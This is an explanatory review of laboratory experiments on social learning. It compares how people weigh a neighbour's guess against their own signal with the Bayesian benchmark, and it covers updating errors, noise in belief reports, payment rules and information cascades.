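# How people weigh a neighbour's guess against their own signal: departures from Bayesian updating and the experiments that identify them

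## The task and the Bayesian benchmark

Social learning is forming or changing beliefs by watching what other people do or by talking with them. A patient who hears that earlier patients on a waiting list refused a donor kidney may take the refusals as a bad sign and refuse it too. Whether the refusals deserve that much weight depends on what the earlier patients knew and how well they used it, which is usually very hard to find out outside a laboratory. In a laboratory, the experimenter controls what each participant sees, so Bayes' rule, the probability theorem that determines how far a piece of evidence should move a belief, gives a correct answer to compare with what participants do.

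Experiments of this kind have repeatedly found that people often give too little weight to what another person's guess reveals, and that some people count the same information twice when guesses build on one another. Identifying either error requires first knowing the correct weight, which is less obvious than it looks because the other person sometimes makes mistakes.

### Two boxes and a coin

Foroughifar (2021), in *Errors in Learning from Others' Choices*, used about the simplest version of the task. Two boxes, X and Y, hold ten balls each, and every participant knows what the boxes contain. For example, X might hold seven white balls and three black ones, and Y three white and seven black. A fair coin toss that nobody sees selects one of the boxes. The selected box is the state, the unknown fact that participants have to judge. A participant sees one ball drawn from that box and guesses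 which box it came from. The ball is a signal, and its precision, the probability that it points to the true state, is 0.7 in this example.

A second participant, the subject, then has to guess the box too. The subject sees the same two boxes and the guess of the first participant, called the neighbour, but neither the coin nor the ball. In Foroughifar's experiment, the neighbours had taken part some months earlier and the subject saw a guess from a different one in each round, so there was little to learn about any particular neighbour and no reason to suspect one of guessing strategically. Neighbours and subjects both had money at stake, and each subject won $12 for every correct guess in two rounds picked at random. In other experiments, the subject also gets a ball and has to combine it with the neighbour's guess.

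### How evidence adds up

Suppose somebody sees a white ball. White balls come out of box X seven times in ten and out of box Y three times in ten, and the coin gave the boxes equal chances. The probability of X is therefore

0.7 × 0.5 / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.7.

With a fair coin and mirror-image boxes, the probability after one ball is just the signal precision. For more than one ball it is easier to work with odds, the ratio of the probability of X to the probability of Y:

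odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio measures how much more often the evidence turns up under X than under Y. For a white ball it is 7/3. If the ball goes back into the box and a second one comes out, the second ball's likelihood ratio multiplies the odds again. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each white ball adds about 0.85 to the log odds and each black ball subtracts the same amount.

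Two white balls bring the log odds to 1.69, or odds of 49 to 9 and a probability of 84.5% for X. A white ball and a black ball cancel out, and the probability goes back to 50%. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that only the difference between the two counts matters in this kind of set-up. Five white balls and three black ones therefore give the same probability as two white ones.

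Many people don't arrive at 84.5% because they average the two pieces of evidence instead of adding them, and the average of 70% and 70% is 70%. Piccione and Rubinstein (2024), in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, gave survey respondents a harder version of the problem. One newborn in a hundred has a certain trait. Of those who test positive on one test, 70% have it; of those who test positive on another, independent test, 20% have it. Respondents were asked how likely a newborn who tests positive on both is to have the trait. The correct answer is 98.3%, because even the weaker test raises the probability to twenty times the base rate. The answers people tended to give were 14%, 20%, 45%, 70% and 76%, of which 45% is the average of the two test figures. Since this question involves no neighbour, the error can't be due to distrust of other people's guesses. A subject who averages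 will seem to ignore a neighbour who agrees with the subject's own ball, but would also ignore a second ball of the same colour.

### What a guess is worth

If the neighbour always picks the box that the ball's colour favours, a guess of X is as informative as a white ball, and the subject should be 70% sure of X. But real neighbours sometimes make mistakes. When Foroughifar's subjects saw a ball themselves, they chose the wrong box for its colour 4.9% of the time. Foroughifar also cites two older experiments in which participants who had only their own signal went against it, about 10% of the time in Anderson and Holt and about 7% in Kübler and Weizsäcker.

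Write q for the precision of the ball and e for the probability that the neighbour picks the box the ball points away from. The neighbour can be right in two ways: the ball is right and the neighbour follows it, or the ball misleads and the neighbour blunders into the truth. The probability that the guess is right is therefore

q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e.

With q = 0.7 and e = 0.05 this comes to 0.68, and with e = 0.1 to 0.66. The loss is proportionally larger in log odds, which is the proper scale for comparison because evidence adds up on it. A guess that is right 68% of the time has log odds of 0.75, compared with 0.85 for the ball, so it is worth about 0.89 of a ball. At 66% it is worth about 0.78 of a ball. The table gives these figures for several error rates, along with what a subject should believe after combining the guess with their own white ball.

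| Neighbour's error rate | Chance the guess is right | Worth relative to a ball | Probability of X after own white ball and a guess of X | Probability of X after own white ball and a guess of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 1 | 84.5% | 50% |
| 5% | 68% | 0.89 | 83.2% | 52.3% |
| 10% | 66% | 0.78 | 81.9% | 54.6% |
| 20% | 62% | 0.58 | 79.2% | 58.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 70% | 70% |

A subject who trusts a neighbour's guess a little less than a ball may therefore be doing exactly what Bayes' rule requires. The last column shows what happens when the subject's ball and the neighbour's guess conflict. If the neighbour never errs, both answers are equally likely to be right. If the neighbour's error rate is above zero, the subject's own ball is the better guide, so siding with it is not evidence of bias.

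A lone guess is another matter. The formula rearranges to

1/2 + (q − 1/2)(1 − 2e),

which stays above one half as long as the ball is informative and the neighbour errs less than half the time. Discounting should lower the subject's confidence in the guessed box, but it can never make the other box the better bet. A subject with no ball who chooses against the neighbour is making a mistake whenever the neighbour is right more often than not, however shaky the neighbour's record.

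Many experiments use balls of several precisions, and the correct weight on a neighbour's guess then depends on how the neighbour's error rate varies with precision. If the neighbour errs 5% of the time whatever the boxes contain, the correct weight falls from 0.90 of a ball at a precision of 0.6 to 0.83 at 0.9, because a small chance of error most weakens evidence that would otherwise be nearly conclusive. But people probably make fewer errors when the answer is clearer. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues assume this in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, where the probability of a wrong choice follows a logistic curve and shrinks as the mistake becomes more costly. If that curve is set to give a 5% error rate at a precision of 0.7, it implies error rates of about 19% at 0.6 and only 0.3% at 0.9. The correct weight then rises with precision, from 0.62 of a ball to 0.99. Foroughifar's data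 lie somewhere between the two assumptions. Errors generally fell as the balls became more precise, but did not vanish even when one box was all white and the other all black. To judge whether a subject discounts guesses too heavily, an experimenter therefore needs the neighbours' actual error rate at each precision, since a single average will mislead.

### What the subject expects of the neighbour

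Subjects learn from the instructions what the boxes contain but not how often neighbours make mistakes, so they have to supply their own value for this error rate, e. Theorists usually set e in one of two ways.

Under common knowledge of rationality, everyone picks the likelier box, everyone knows that everyone does, and so on, so e is zero. With a single neighbour, only the first level of this knowledge matters, namely the subject's belief that the neighbour follows the ball. Çelen, Geng and Li (2020), in *Belief Error and Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, set out what this belief requires. For a guess to be interchangeable with a ball, the subject must think that the neighbour updates by Bayes' rule, then chooses the box he or she believes likelier, and has no hidden reason to prefer one box.

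Rational expectations is a different assumption, that the subject's beliefs about how guesses relate to the state are correct. If signals are right 70% of the time and neighbours guess against their own signal 5% of the time, the subject should treat their guesses as right 68% of the time. Treating them as right 70% of the time would be slightly wrong. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, describe players with rational expectations as working out their payoffs from the true signal precisions, and they estimate from the experimental record how often participants choose each option. The assumption can therefore be tested without asking participants about their beliefs. The study they comment on, Weizsäcker's (2010) *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, tests whether people abandon their own signal when, in the data, it is more likely to be wrong than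 right.

A subject can have rational expectations even if the neighbour is not rational. In the model of Goeree and colleagues, for example, players make mistakes, and everyone knows how the mistakes are distributed and allows for them. The subject can also be bad at probability, and may correctly predict how many mistakes a neighbour will make but still get the arithmetic wrong.

The distinction changes what counts as a bias. Suppose neighbours err 5% of the time but a subject believes they err 20% of the time. The subject will be 62% sure of the guessed box, compared with 70% if rationality were common knowledge. Only part of that gap is a mistake. The drop from 70% to 68% is a sensible allowance for neighbours' errors, and the drop from 68% to 62% comes from overestimating those errors. Çelen and colleagues separate the two parts in this way. A study that used the ball as its benchmark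 would count the whole gap as bias and overstate how badly people learn from each other.

### Three sources of departure

A subject can understand the neighbour correctly and still make mistakes. Foroughifar sorts the possible mistakes into three types.

An updating error is a departure from Bayes' rule that would also occur if no other person were involved. The usual way to measure it goes back to Grether (1980), in *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model*, who tested whether people ignore prior information when they revise their beliefs. A fair coin takes that problem away, since the prior odds are even, and what remains is a single number c, the updating weight:

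odds after the evidence = (likelihood ratio)^c.

On the log scale, the subject multiplies every signal by c. A Bayesian has c = 1. Someone with c = 0.5 who sees a white ball from the 7–3 boxes is only 60% sure of X, while someone with c = 2 is 84.5% sure, as if they had seen two white balls. As long as c is positive, the belief stays on the correct side of 50%, so too low a weight makes a person underconfident after a single signal but does not by itself make them choose the wrong box.

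A violation of rational expectations, the error described on the previous pages, is a wrong belief about how the neighbour's guess relates to the state. It can occur only when another person, or something else that makes guesses, is involved.

A choice error happens after the belief has formed. The subject thinks X is more likely but picks Y, through inattention, a misclick, or for no identifiable reason. The neighbour's error rate e can include both choice errors and errors in the neighbour's own updating. The subject does not need to tell them apart to value the guess.

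Choices alone are not enough to distinguish these faults. A subject who sees a white ball and picks Y may have wrongly believed that Y was more likely, or may have correctly favoured X and chosen carelessly. Foroughifar therefore asks subjects, after each choice, how likely they think it is to be correct. An answer of 60% means that the subject favoured Y, while an answer of 35% means that the subject favoured X and made a choice error.

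For the other two, stated beliefs are not enough either. Suppose neighbours err 5% of the time, and a subject who sees a neighbour guess X reports 68%. The subject might be a perfect Bayesian with rational expectations, or might equally be someone who thinks neighbours never err but underuses all evidence, with an updating weight of 0.89. The second is plausible, since Foroughifar estimated an average weight of 0.888 from the rounds in which subjects saw balls. Telling them apart requires seeing how the same person responds to a ball. If the weight is low for both balls and guesses, the subject is making an updating error. Any further shortfall that appears only with guesses must come from what the subject expects of the neighbour, and one can then ask whether that expectation is accurate.

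The comparison assumes that people apply the same updating weight to a guess as to a ball. This is plausible when the two carry nearly the same information, but the design does not prove it. The comparison also assumes that the stated probabilities are close to what people believe, although random variation in the answers can distort averages.

### Neglect and double counting

Neglect of the neighbour's information means giving a guess less weight than its actual accuracy warrants, whatever the cause. If neighbours are right 68% of the time and a subject reports 60%, the subject is giving the guess a little over half the warranted weight in log odds. The subject could believe that neighbours err a quarter of the time, or could know the true error rate and apply an updating weight of c = 0.54.

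With a lone guess, neglect appears only in stated confidence. To detect it in choices, the experimenter has to make the two pieces of evidence conflict and the neighbour's stronger. Suppose the neighbour's ball has a precision of 0.8, the subject's own ball has a precision of 0.7, and they point to different boxes. The subject should follow the neighbour unless the neighbour errs more than one time in six. A subject who follows their own ball when the neighbour errs 5% of the time gives up expected earnings.

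Double counting, or redundancy neglect, is the opposite error, in which people treat guesses that share a source as independent evidence. Suppose one neighbour sees a white ball and guesses X. A second neighbour sees no ball, only that guess, and sensibly repeats it. The subject sees both guesses and knows how they came about. Both guesses rest on one ball, so if neither neighbour errs, the probability of X is 70%. A subject who counts two balls will say 84.5%. If the subject also holds a black ball, the correct probability is 50%, but the double counter will be 70% sure of X and guess it despite holding evidence for Y.

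The shared source is seldom so easy to spot outside the laboratory. Çelen and colleagues note that the people one observes have often based their choices on the choices of others, who did the same. In an information cascade, where people follow their predecessors whatever their own signals, a long run of identical guesses may reflect the information from only a couple of balls. Bikhchandani and colleagues also describe loops, in which a person's choice influences a chain of observers whose choices then influence that person.

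The two errors can also cancel out. A subject who gives half weight to each of two copied guesses underweights each guess and counts the same information twice, but still arrives at the correct answer of 70%. In an experiment where guesses build on one another, average beliefs can therefore look correct even when subjects make both errors.

### A guess or a stated probability

The discussion so far assumes that the subject knows the precision of the neighbour's ball. The guess of a neighbour who never errs then reveals what the neighbour saw, because the neighbour could have seen only two things. When signals vary in strength and the subject does not know how strong the neighbour's was, a two-way guess reveals less, because the neighbour picks X whether the evidence for X is faint or overwhelming.

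Suppose that the neighbour's ball has a precision of 0.6 or 0.9 with equal chance, and that only the neighbour knows which. The neighbour's guess is then right 75% of the time on average, and a subject who sees only the guess should treat it as 75% reliable. If the neighbour stated a probability instead, the subject would learn whether the guess was 60% or 90% reliable. Suppose also that the subject's own ball has a precision of 0.7. With only the guess, the subject does best by always siding with the neighbour, and is right 75% of the time. Knowing the stated probability raises this to 80%, because the subject can side with the neighbour at 90% and with their own ball at 60%.

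In *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, Çelen and Kariv (2004) used signals that vary continuously and a choice between two actions. Even a perfect Bayesian observer then learns less from a neighbour's choice than the neighbour knew, and the gap can be large. Neglect of a neighbour's guess therefore has to be measured against what the guess reveals, not what the neighbour saw.

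## How noise in belief reports can look like neglect

Suppose 100 subjects each see the guess of a neighbour (possibly a computer program) who always follows a ball with a precision of 0.7. The guess is then exactly as informative as the ball, so everyone should be 70% sure of the guessed box. The average report is 68%. Very different groups of people can produce this average, including some in which almost everyone answers correctly, so it is not enough to conclude that subjects slightly neglect the neighbour's information.

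### Three groups with the same average

An average report of 68% among 100 subjects could arise if everyone reports 68%, if 95 report 70% and five report 30% (perhaps because those five mixed up the boxes), or if 90 report 70% and ten report 50%.

| Reports | Average | Updating weight | Median | Reports below 50% | Reports of exactly 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All report 68% | 68% | 0.89 | 68% | 0 | 0 |
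| 95 report 70%, 5 report 30% | 68% | 0.90 | 70% | 5 | 0 |
| 90 report 70%, 10 report 50% | 68% | 0.90 | 70% | 0 | 10 |

The updating weight in the table is the average log odds of the reports divided by the log odds of the correct answer. The log odds of 30% are the negative of the log odds of 70%, so each reversed report cancels a correct one, which leaves the equivalent of 90 correct reports. An answer of 50% has log odds of zero, so ten of them also leave 90, and no ordinary experiment could distinguish the resulting weight of 0.90 from 0.89.

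Using more precise balls would not help much in separating noise from neglect. For a ball of precision q, the average report is 0.9q + 0.05 whether 5% of subjects reverse their answers or 10% answer 50%. At a precision of 0.9, this average is 86%, compared with 87.6% if everyone applies a weight of 0.89. The same formula gives the accuracy of a neighbour who errs 5% of the time, so the average would also be the same if subjects made no slips but wrongly thought that the program did.

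A histogram of the reports separates the three groups but does not explain the odd answers. The ten subjects at 50% may have given up on the problem, or they may believe that the neighbour's guess is worthless, which would be severe neglect by a minority. A subject who reports 30% may have misread the screen or may think the neighbour is usually wrong. To distinguish these explanations, one has to see how the same subjects answer when there is no neighbour.

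### Slips, default answers, rounding and limits

Reversed answers are rare in most experiments, but each one introduces a large error. A subject who enters the probability of the wrong box is off by 40 percentage points when the correct answer is 70%, and by 80 when it is 90%.

Answers of 50% are harder to interpret because 50% is sometimes the right answer and sometimes a way of saying "I don't know". Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) take many of the 50% answers in surveys to mean "I don't know".

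Rounding can hide a real difference or exaggerate one. If subjects round to the nearest five, someone who correctly believes that a neighbour is right 68% of the time reports 70%, and seems not to have allowed for the neighbour's mistakes. Someone who believes 67% reports 65%, and seems to have allowed too much for them.

Noise also biases the average report near the ends of the scale. If the correct answer is 95% and subjects are equally likely to err by ten points in either direction, those who err low report 85%, but those who err high can report only 100%, so the average is 92.5%. The problem is worse on the log odds scale, because a report of 100% has infinite log odds and the analyst has to replace it with a finite value. If 95 subjects report 70% and five report 100%, recoding 100% as 99% gives an updating weight of 1.22, while recoding it as 99.9% gives 1.36.

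### Doubt about one's own calculation

People may also pull their answers towards 50% because they don't trust their own arithmetic. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, measured this doubt in an online experiment with 500 people, who saw no neighbours' guesses. A computer picked one of two bags of red and blue balls, with odds that participants knew, and showed them one, three or five balls from it. Participants stated the probability that the computer had picked bag A, then how certain they were that the best possible answer lay within one percentage point of their own. Their cognitive uncertainty is 100% minus that certainty.

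Participants expressed some uncertainty about 93% of their answers, and the more uncertain answers were closer to 50%. When the correct probability was one point higher, reports were 0.71 points higher with no cognitive uncertainty, but only about 0.50 points higher with a cognitive uncertainty of 50%. If the correct answer is 70%, these estimates imply an average report of about 69% with no cognitive uncertainty and about 61% with a cognitive uncertainty of 50%. In an experiment with neighbours, a report of 61% would look like substantial neglect.

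In the model behind these estimates, the average report is a mixture of the correct answer and a default close to 50%. If the correct answer is 70% and has 90% weight, the average report is 68%. Enke and Graeber accept two interpretations of the mixture without choosing between them. Everyone may shade their answer slightly towards the default and report about 68%. Alternatively, people may work the problem out nine times in ten and otherwise answer at random, so that most reports are 70% and the rest are scattered. Some of the variation seems to be random. When participants faced the same problem twice, their two answers tended to differ more if they had expressed more uncertainty, with a correlation of 0.30.

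### Payment rules that pull reports towards 50%

Experimenters often pay subjects for accurate reports so that they take the question seriously. Under a common method, the quadratic scoring rule, the payment falls with the square of the error. A subject who reports probability r for box X might receive 1 − (1 − r)² dollars if the box is X and 1 − r² if it is Y. Someone who thinks X is 70% likely earns the most on average by reporting 70%, which pays $0.91 if the box is X and $0.51 if it is Y. A report of 50% pays $0.75 either way. Risk-averse subjects will therefore report something closer to 50%, accepting a slightly lower average payment to narrow the gap between the two outcomes. If this subject's utility is the square root of money, for example, the best report is about 65%.

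Hossain and Okui (2013) proposed the binarized scoring rule in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* to solve this. Under the rule, a subject's report determines their chance of winning a fixed prize, not how much money they receive. Since a subject either wins the prize or doesn't, risk aversion should make no difference, and anyone who wants the best chance of winning should report their true belief.

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told participants the probability that a red urn had been selected and asked them to report it back. When the screen showed the chance of winning for every possible report, 41.5% of reports were wrong, compared with 21.7% when participants were told only that honest reporting would maximise their chance of winning. Excluding rounds in which the true probability was 50%, more than half of the wrong reports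 made with the full details on screen lay between the true probability and 50%.

The rule penalizes such reports very little. If the true probability is 80%, a report of 70% lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, but it raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the less likely urn was the one selected. A few participants said afterwards that they had stayed at 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize.

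The same thing happened when participants saw balls and had to update. Where the correct answer was close to neither 50% nor certainty, 11.6% of reports were exactly 50% with the payment details on screen, compared with 2.9% without them. If all other reports were 70%, the averages would be 67.7% and 69.4%. The payment details could therefore account for 1.7 points of the two-point shortfall in the 68% example. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the same data and confirmed the bias towards the centre.

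Unpaid belief reports may be no worse than paid ones. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared payment methods online and found larger errors under the binarized rule than when they simply asked for beliefs, according to a summary of *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* Foroughifar also left the reports unpaid, partly because a pilot using a version of the quadratic rule had produced similar answers.

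Such compression can also hide a real difference. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on gender and competition, in which men had been more overconfident than women. They found the gap again only among participants who had not seen the payment details. Similarly, a payment rule that pushes all reports towards 50% could make real neglect of a neighbour look smaller than it is.

### Weak and strong signals

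Even with a single signal, the updating weight depends on the signal's strength. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 online participants one card from one of two decks and asked which deck it came from. They varied the mix of suits so that the card's precision ranged from 0.505 to 0.953. Earlier experiments with a single signal of this kind had not used precisions below 0.6, and had mostly found that people update too little.

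Participants gave the weakest cards more than twice the correct weight and the strongest about two thirds of the correct weight. They went from overweighting to underweighting at a precision of about 0.64. If S is the log odds of a signal, participants on average behaved as if it were 0.88 × S^0.76. The table shows what this formula implies.

| Signal precision | Updating weight | Implied report |
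|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.29 | 56.5% |
| 0.6 | 1.09 | 60.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.92 | 68.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 75.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 83.2% |

At a precision of 0.7 the implied report is 68.5%, with no neighbour anywhere in the experiment.

Augenblick and colleagues think that people know which deck a card favours but have only a rough idea of how strongly, so they move their estimate towards a middling strength. In support of this, the pattern was stronger among participants whose weights varied more from question to question, and it weakened with practice. Rounding is probably not the main explanation, because the pattern held up in a second experiment with 500 more people, where one deck started with a probability of a half, a third or a quarter, so the distance to the nearest round number varied. Rounding could still contribute for the weakest cards, since someone who answers 51% when the correct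 answer is 50.5% has doubled the weight.

These results mean that a guess can be fairly compared only with a ball of the same strength. Suppose a subject sees a ball with a precision of 0.6 and, in another round, the guess of a neighbour who is right 80% of the time. The formula predicts weights of 1.09 for the ball and 0.81 for the guess, which looks like neglect even if the subject treats guesses exactly like balls. Comparing unequal strengths can also make the subject seem to trust neighbours too much. A neighbour who sees a ball with a precision of 0.9 but guesses against it 20% of the time is right 74% of the time. The formula predicts a weight of 0.87 for that guess and 0.73 for the ball itself.

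Augenblick and colleagues found that people react less to several signals than to a single signal of the same total strength. So when subjects see a guess together with their own ball, a fair test compares their reaction with the reaction to two balls.

### Remedies and their assumptions

The obvious remedy is a matched task without a neighbour, in which subjects see a ball that is as accurate as the neighbour's guess and answer on the same scale for the same payment. Subjects must also answer the same question in both tasks, because the question can affect how they use the information. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people given the same information reacted too little when they inferred the state but too much when they revised their forecasts.

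A matched task works only if noise is equal in both tasks, and this is the assumption most likely to fail. Foroughifar's subjects picked the wrong box and believed in it in 3.1% of rounds when they saw a ball, and in 9.5% when they saw a neighbour's guess. If every report in those rounds had been 30% for the correct box and every other report 70%, the averages would be 68.8% after a ball and 66.2% after a guess. That 2.6-point gap could come from mistrust of the neighbour or from a more confusing task. Reports also varied more between subjects after a guess than after a ball. This is not clear evidence of extra noise, because people can reasonably disagree about how often neighbours make mistakes, but not about the contents of a box.

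Reports are probably noisier when the evidence is a neighbour's guess than when it is a ball. In another of Enke and Graeber's experiments, with 700 people, participants sometimes knew the ball's precision only to within ten points. The correct answer stayed the same, but cognitive uncertainty rose by a third and reports moved closer to 50%. A neighbour with an unknown error rate poses much the same problem. A subject might therefore give a guess less weight than a ball without overestimating the neighbour's error rate. That would still be neglect, but caused by the difficulty of the problem. The best control is probably a ball whose precision is as uncertain as the neighbour's.

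Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, propose a model in which complex environments lead people to overreact, so harder tasks may not always push reports towards 50%. Correcting for unequal noise therefore requires measuring it in both tasks.

Giving both tasks to the same person removes the effect of stable habits, such as rounding to the nearest ten or answering 50% whenever a problem looks hard. This helps a lot if people differ consistently, and in Enke and Graeber's data, differences between people explained about half the variation in cognitive uncertainty. But it only works if the habits stay the same across both tasks. In one version of the experiment by Danz and colleagues, participants learned about the payments gradually, and the share of wrong reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. If the task with the neighbour's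 guess always came second, a drift like this would look like neglect. Foroughifar randomised the task order to guard against this.

Repeated reports on the same problem show how much a person's answers vary when nothing else does. Someone who reports 70% and then 30% has probably slipped once, while someone who reports 68% twice probably means it. This assumes that subjects don't remember and copy their earlier answer, and that slips are independent. Repetition can't show whether a person who answers 50% every time means it. Averaging the repeated reports doesn't remove the bias either, because reversed answers pull the average towards 50% however many reports are collected.

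Asking subjects to choose a box as well as report a belief helps to identify reversals. A subject who gives the box the neighbour guessed a 30% chance but still picks it has probably misused the scale, while one who picks the other box seems to mean the 30%. This method fails if a single mistake spoils both answers, as when the subject misreads the neighbour's guess.

Finally, a statistical model can estimate bias and noise together. The analyst might assume that everyone applies the same updating weight, that some fraction of reports are reversed and that another fraction are answers of 50%, and then find the weight and fractions that best fit all the reports. Applied to the group with five reports of 30%, this model would give a weight of 1 and a reversal rate of 5%. A model that allowed only small, symmetric errors around each person's belief would give a lower weight in order to fit those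 five reports. The estimated weight therefore depends on the kind of noise the analyst allows for. Çelen and colleagues, for example, assume that beliefs vary randomly around the correct probability, which rules out a general tendency to underweight evidence.

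## Choices made in sequence: when people follow others against their own signal

Choices avoid much of the noise in belief reports, but they reveal neglect only when the ball a participant drew conflicts with stronger evidence from neighbours' guesses. Such conflicts are common in games where people guess one after another. *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) introduced the version that most later experiments adapt.

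### How a cascade forms

Six participants take turns guessing which box was selected. Each privately sees one ball drawn from that box, and the ball is then put back. Each also sees every earlier guess. The balls have a precision of 2/3, and participants are paid for a correct guess whatever the others do. Suppose the selected box is Y, but the first two balls are white, which favours X. The table shows what happens if everyone follows Bayes' rule and knows that the others do too.

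| Participant | Own ball | Probability of X | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | 67% | X |
| 2 | White | 80% | X |
| 3 | Black | 67% | X |
| 4 | Black | 67% | X |
| 5 | Black | 67% | X |
| 6 | Black | 67% | X |

The third participant infers from the first two guesses that both balls were white, and their own black ball can't outweigh two white ones. The fourth knows the third would have guessed X with either ball, so the third guess adds no information, and the fourth and everyone after them face the same problem as the third. All six guess X, although four of the six balls were black and anyone who saw them all would be 80% sure of Y.

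The first two balls both point to the right box with probability 4/9 and both to the wrong one with probability 1/9. Otherwise they differ. If participants follow their own ball when it conflicts with a single guess, the first two guesses then cancel out, and the third participant is in the same position as the first. A cascade eventually forms, and it is on the wrong box with probability 1/5.

The third participant is the first with a reason to go against their own ball, but the reason is not very strong. When the first two participants guess X and the third draws a ball that favours Y, X is 67% likely if the first two always follow their own balls, and 63% likely if they guess against them 5% of the time. If they do so more than about 24% of the time, the third participant should guess Y.

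### Cascades in the laboratory

By Goeree and colleagues' count, a cascade formed and lasted in 64% of Anderson and Holt's 45 sequences, and formed but later broke in 27%. Participants whose ball contradicted the cascade guessed against it more than a quarter of the time. Even among those whose ball agreed with the cascade, nearly 5% guessed against it.

A cascade has little time to break in a sequence of six guesses, so Goeree and colleagues ran 322 sequences of 20 or 40 participants, with balls that indicated the correct box with probability 5/9 or 2/3. If everyone were perfectly rational, almost every sequence would contain a cascade that lasts to the end, but only 25 did. In 84% of the breaks, the participant held a ball that contradicted the cascade, so the breaks were informative. When a cascade on the wrong box broke, the next one was on the right box in about 21% of cases, while a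 break in a cascade on the right box led to one on the wrong box in less than 6%.

How informative a run of guesses is depends on how often neighbours make mistakes and how often they stick to their own signals, so we can't tell from the rules of the game alone whether someone who breaks a cascade is making a mistake.

### The record as a benchmark

Weizsäcker avoided this problem by looking up how often each choice would have won in data from 13 experiments, which covered 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants. Hanson's *The Wisdom Of Others* quotes these figures from the published article. Each participant had a private signal, saw any earlier guesses, and chose between two options with two possible payoffs.

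Suppose that in one experiment 40 participants saw two guesses of X and then drew a black ball, and that X was the selected box in 26 of those rounds. Guessing X, against their own ball, would have been right 65% of the time. Calculating this figure requires no theory of how the neighbours behave, because any slips, copying or stubbornness on their part already affect how often their guesses are right.

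Participants with rational expectations who always choose the better option would contradict their own signal whenever doing so wins more than half the time. The test also allows for mistakes, assuming that equally costly ones are equally common in both directions. Participants should then contradict their signal half the time when both options pay the same. Weizsäcker therefore fitted a line relating the share of choices that contradict the signal to the estimated payoff from contradicting it, with the prize set to 1. Under rational expectations, the line should pass through the point where the share and the payoff are both 0.5.

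The payoff estimates are poor for situations that rarely occurred. If a situation came up three times, the estimate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. These errors flatten the fitted line, because participants can't respond to luck in rounds they never saw. To correct for this, Weizsäcker used an instrumental variable, a second measure that is correlated with the true payoff but not with the error in the first estimate. An estimate of the same payoff from a separate set of rounds would qualify.

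Weizsäcker's web appendix repeats the regression on subsets of the data. One subset leaves out Nöth and Weber's (2003) *Information Aggregation with Random Ordering*, which supplied nearly half of the choices. The last column of the table gives the payoff at which the instrumented line reaches one half.

| Situations included | Choices | Slope, ordinary regression | Slope, instrumental variable | Payoff at which half contradict their signal |
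|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen more than 10 times | 15,734 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Seen more than 30 times | 11,946 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Seen more than 100 times | 7,291 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.66 |
| Seen more than once, without Nöth and Weber | 11,836 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.65 |

The ordinary slope depends heavily on how often the situations recur, while the instrumented slope stays close to 1, so the instrument seems to work. But in all four subsets, the line misses the point it should pass through when both options pay the same. It implies that participants in that case contradict their signal only 31% to 35% of the time.

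According to Weizsäcker's published figure, half of participants contradict their own signal when the payoff from doing so is 0.68. The odds that the signal is wrong must therefore exceed about 2:1 before most participants contradict it, when 1:1 should be enough. When contradicting the signal was the better choice, participants did so only 44% of the time. Weizsäcker's 2008 working paper puts their earnings in these situations at 53% of what was possible, only slightly more than they would have earned by choosing at random.

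Participants can fail this test of rational expectations for different reasons. One might think that neighbours guess at random, while another might know exactly how often neighbours err but count their own ball twice. The 2:1 result alone therefore does not show that people misjudge their neighbours.

### Luck in the coin and the balls

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found that Weizsäcker's payoff estimates include luck that participants with rational expectations would ignore, because they knew the true probabilities. In an experiment with few rounds, a fair coin may select X in 60% of them, and the balls may be right more or less often than their precision implies. In four experimental treatments, bad luck distorted the estimates so much that the first participant, who had no other information, would have appeared to earn more by guessing against their own ball.

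The correction splits the odds of X into three parts:

odds of X = prior odds × likelihood ratio of own ball × likelihood ratios of the earlier guesses.

The instructions fix the first two parts. Only the third must be estimated from the data, using the share of neighbours who guessed X after each colour of ball. Suppose that 95% of neighbours with a white ball guess X, that 10% of those with a black ball do, and that the precision is 2/3. Neighbours then guess X 66.7% of the time if the box is X and 38.3% of the time if it is Y, so a guess of X has a likelihood ratio of 1.74, compared with 2 for a white ball.

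To find out how much the flaw matters, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues calculated how participants with rational expectations would behave in the same situations if they made random mistakes. By Weizsäcker's method, the payoff from contradicting their signal had to reach 0.66 before half of these unbiased participants appeared to do so if they made many mistakes, or 0.56 if they made few. The method misleads because contradicting one's signal seldom pays well. In the version with many mistakes, no true payoff was above 0.68, but the estimates went as high as 1. An estimate well above one half is often too high by chance, and participants who sensibly follow their own signal in such a situation look stubborn.

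The figure of 0.66 nearly matches Weizsäcker's 0.68 without any bias, but only if people are implausibly careless. They would guess against a lone ball of precision 2/3 about 38% of the time, compared with 5% to 10% in experiments. In the version with few mistakes, they would do so less than 1% of the time, so the true effect of the flaw probably lies between the two versions' estimates.

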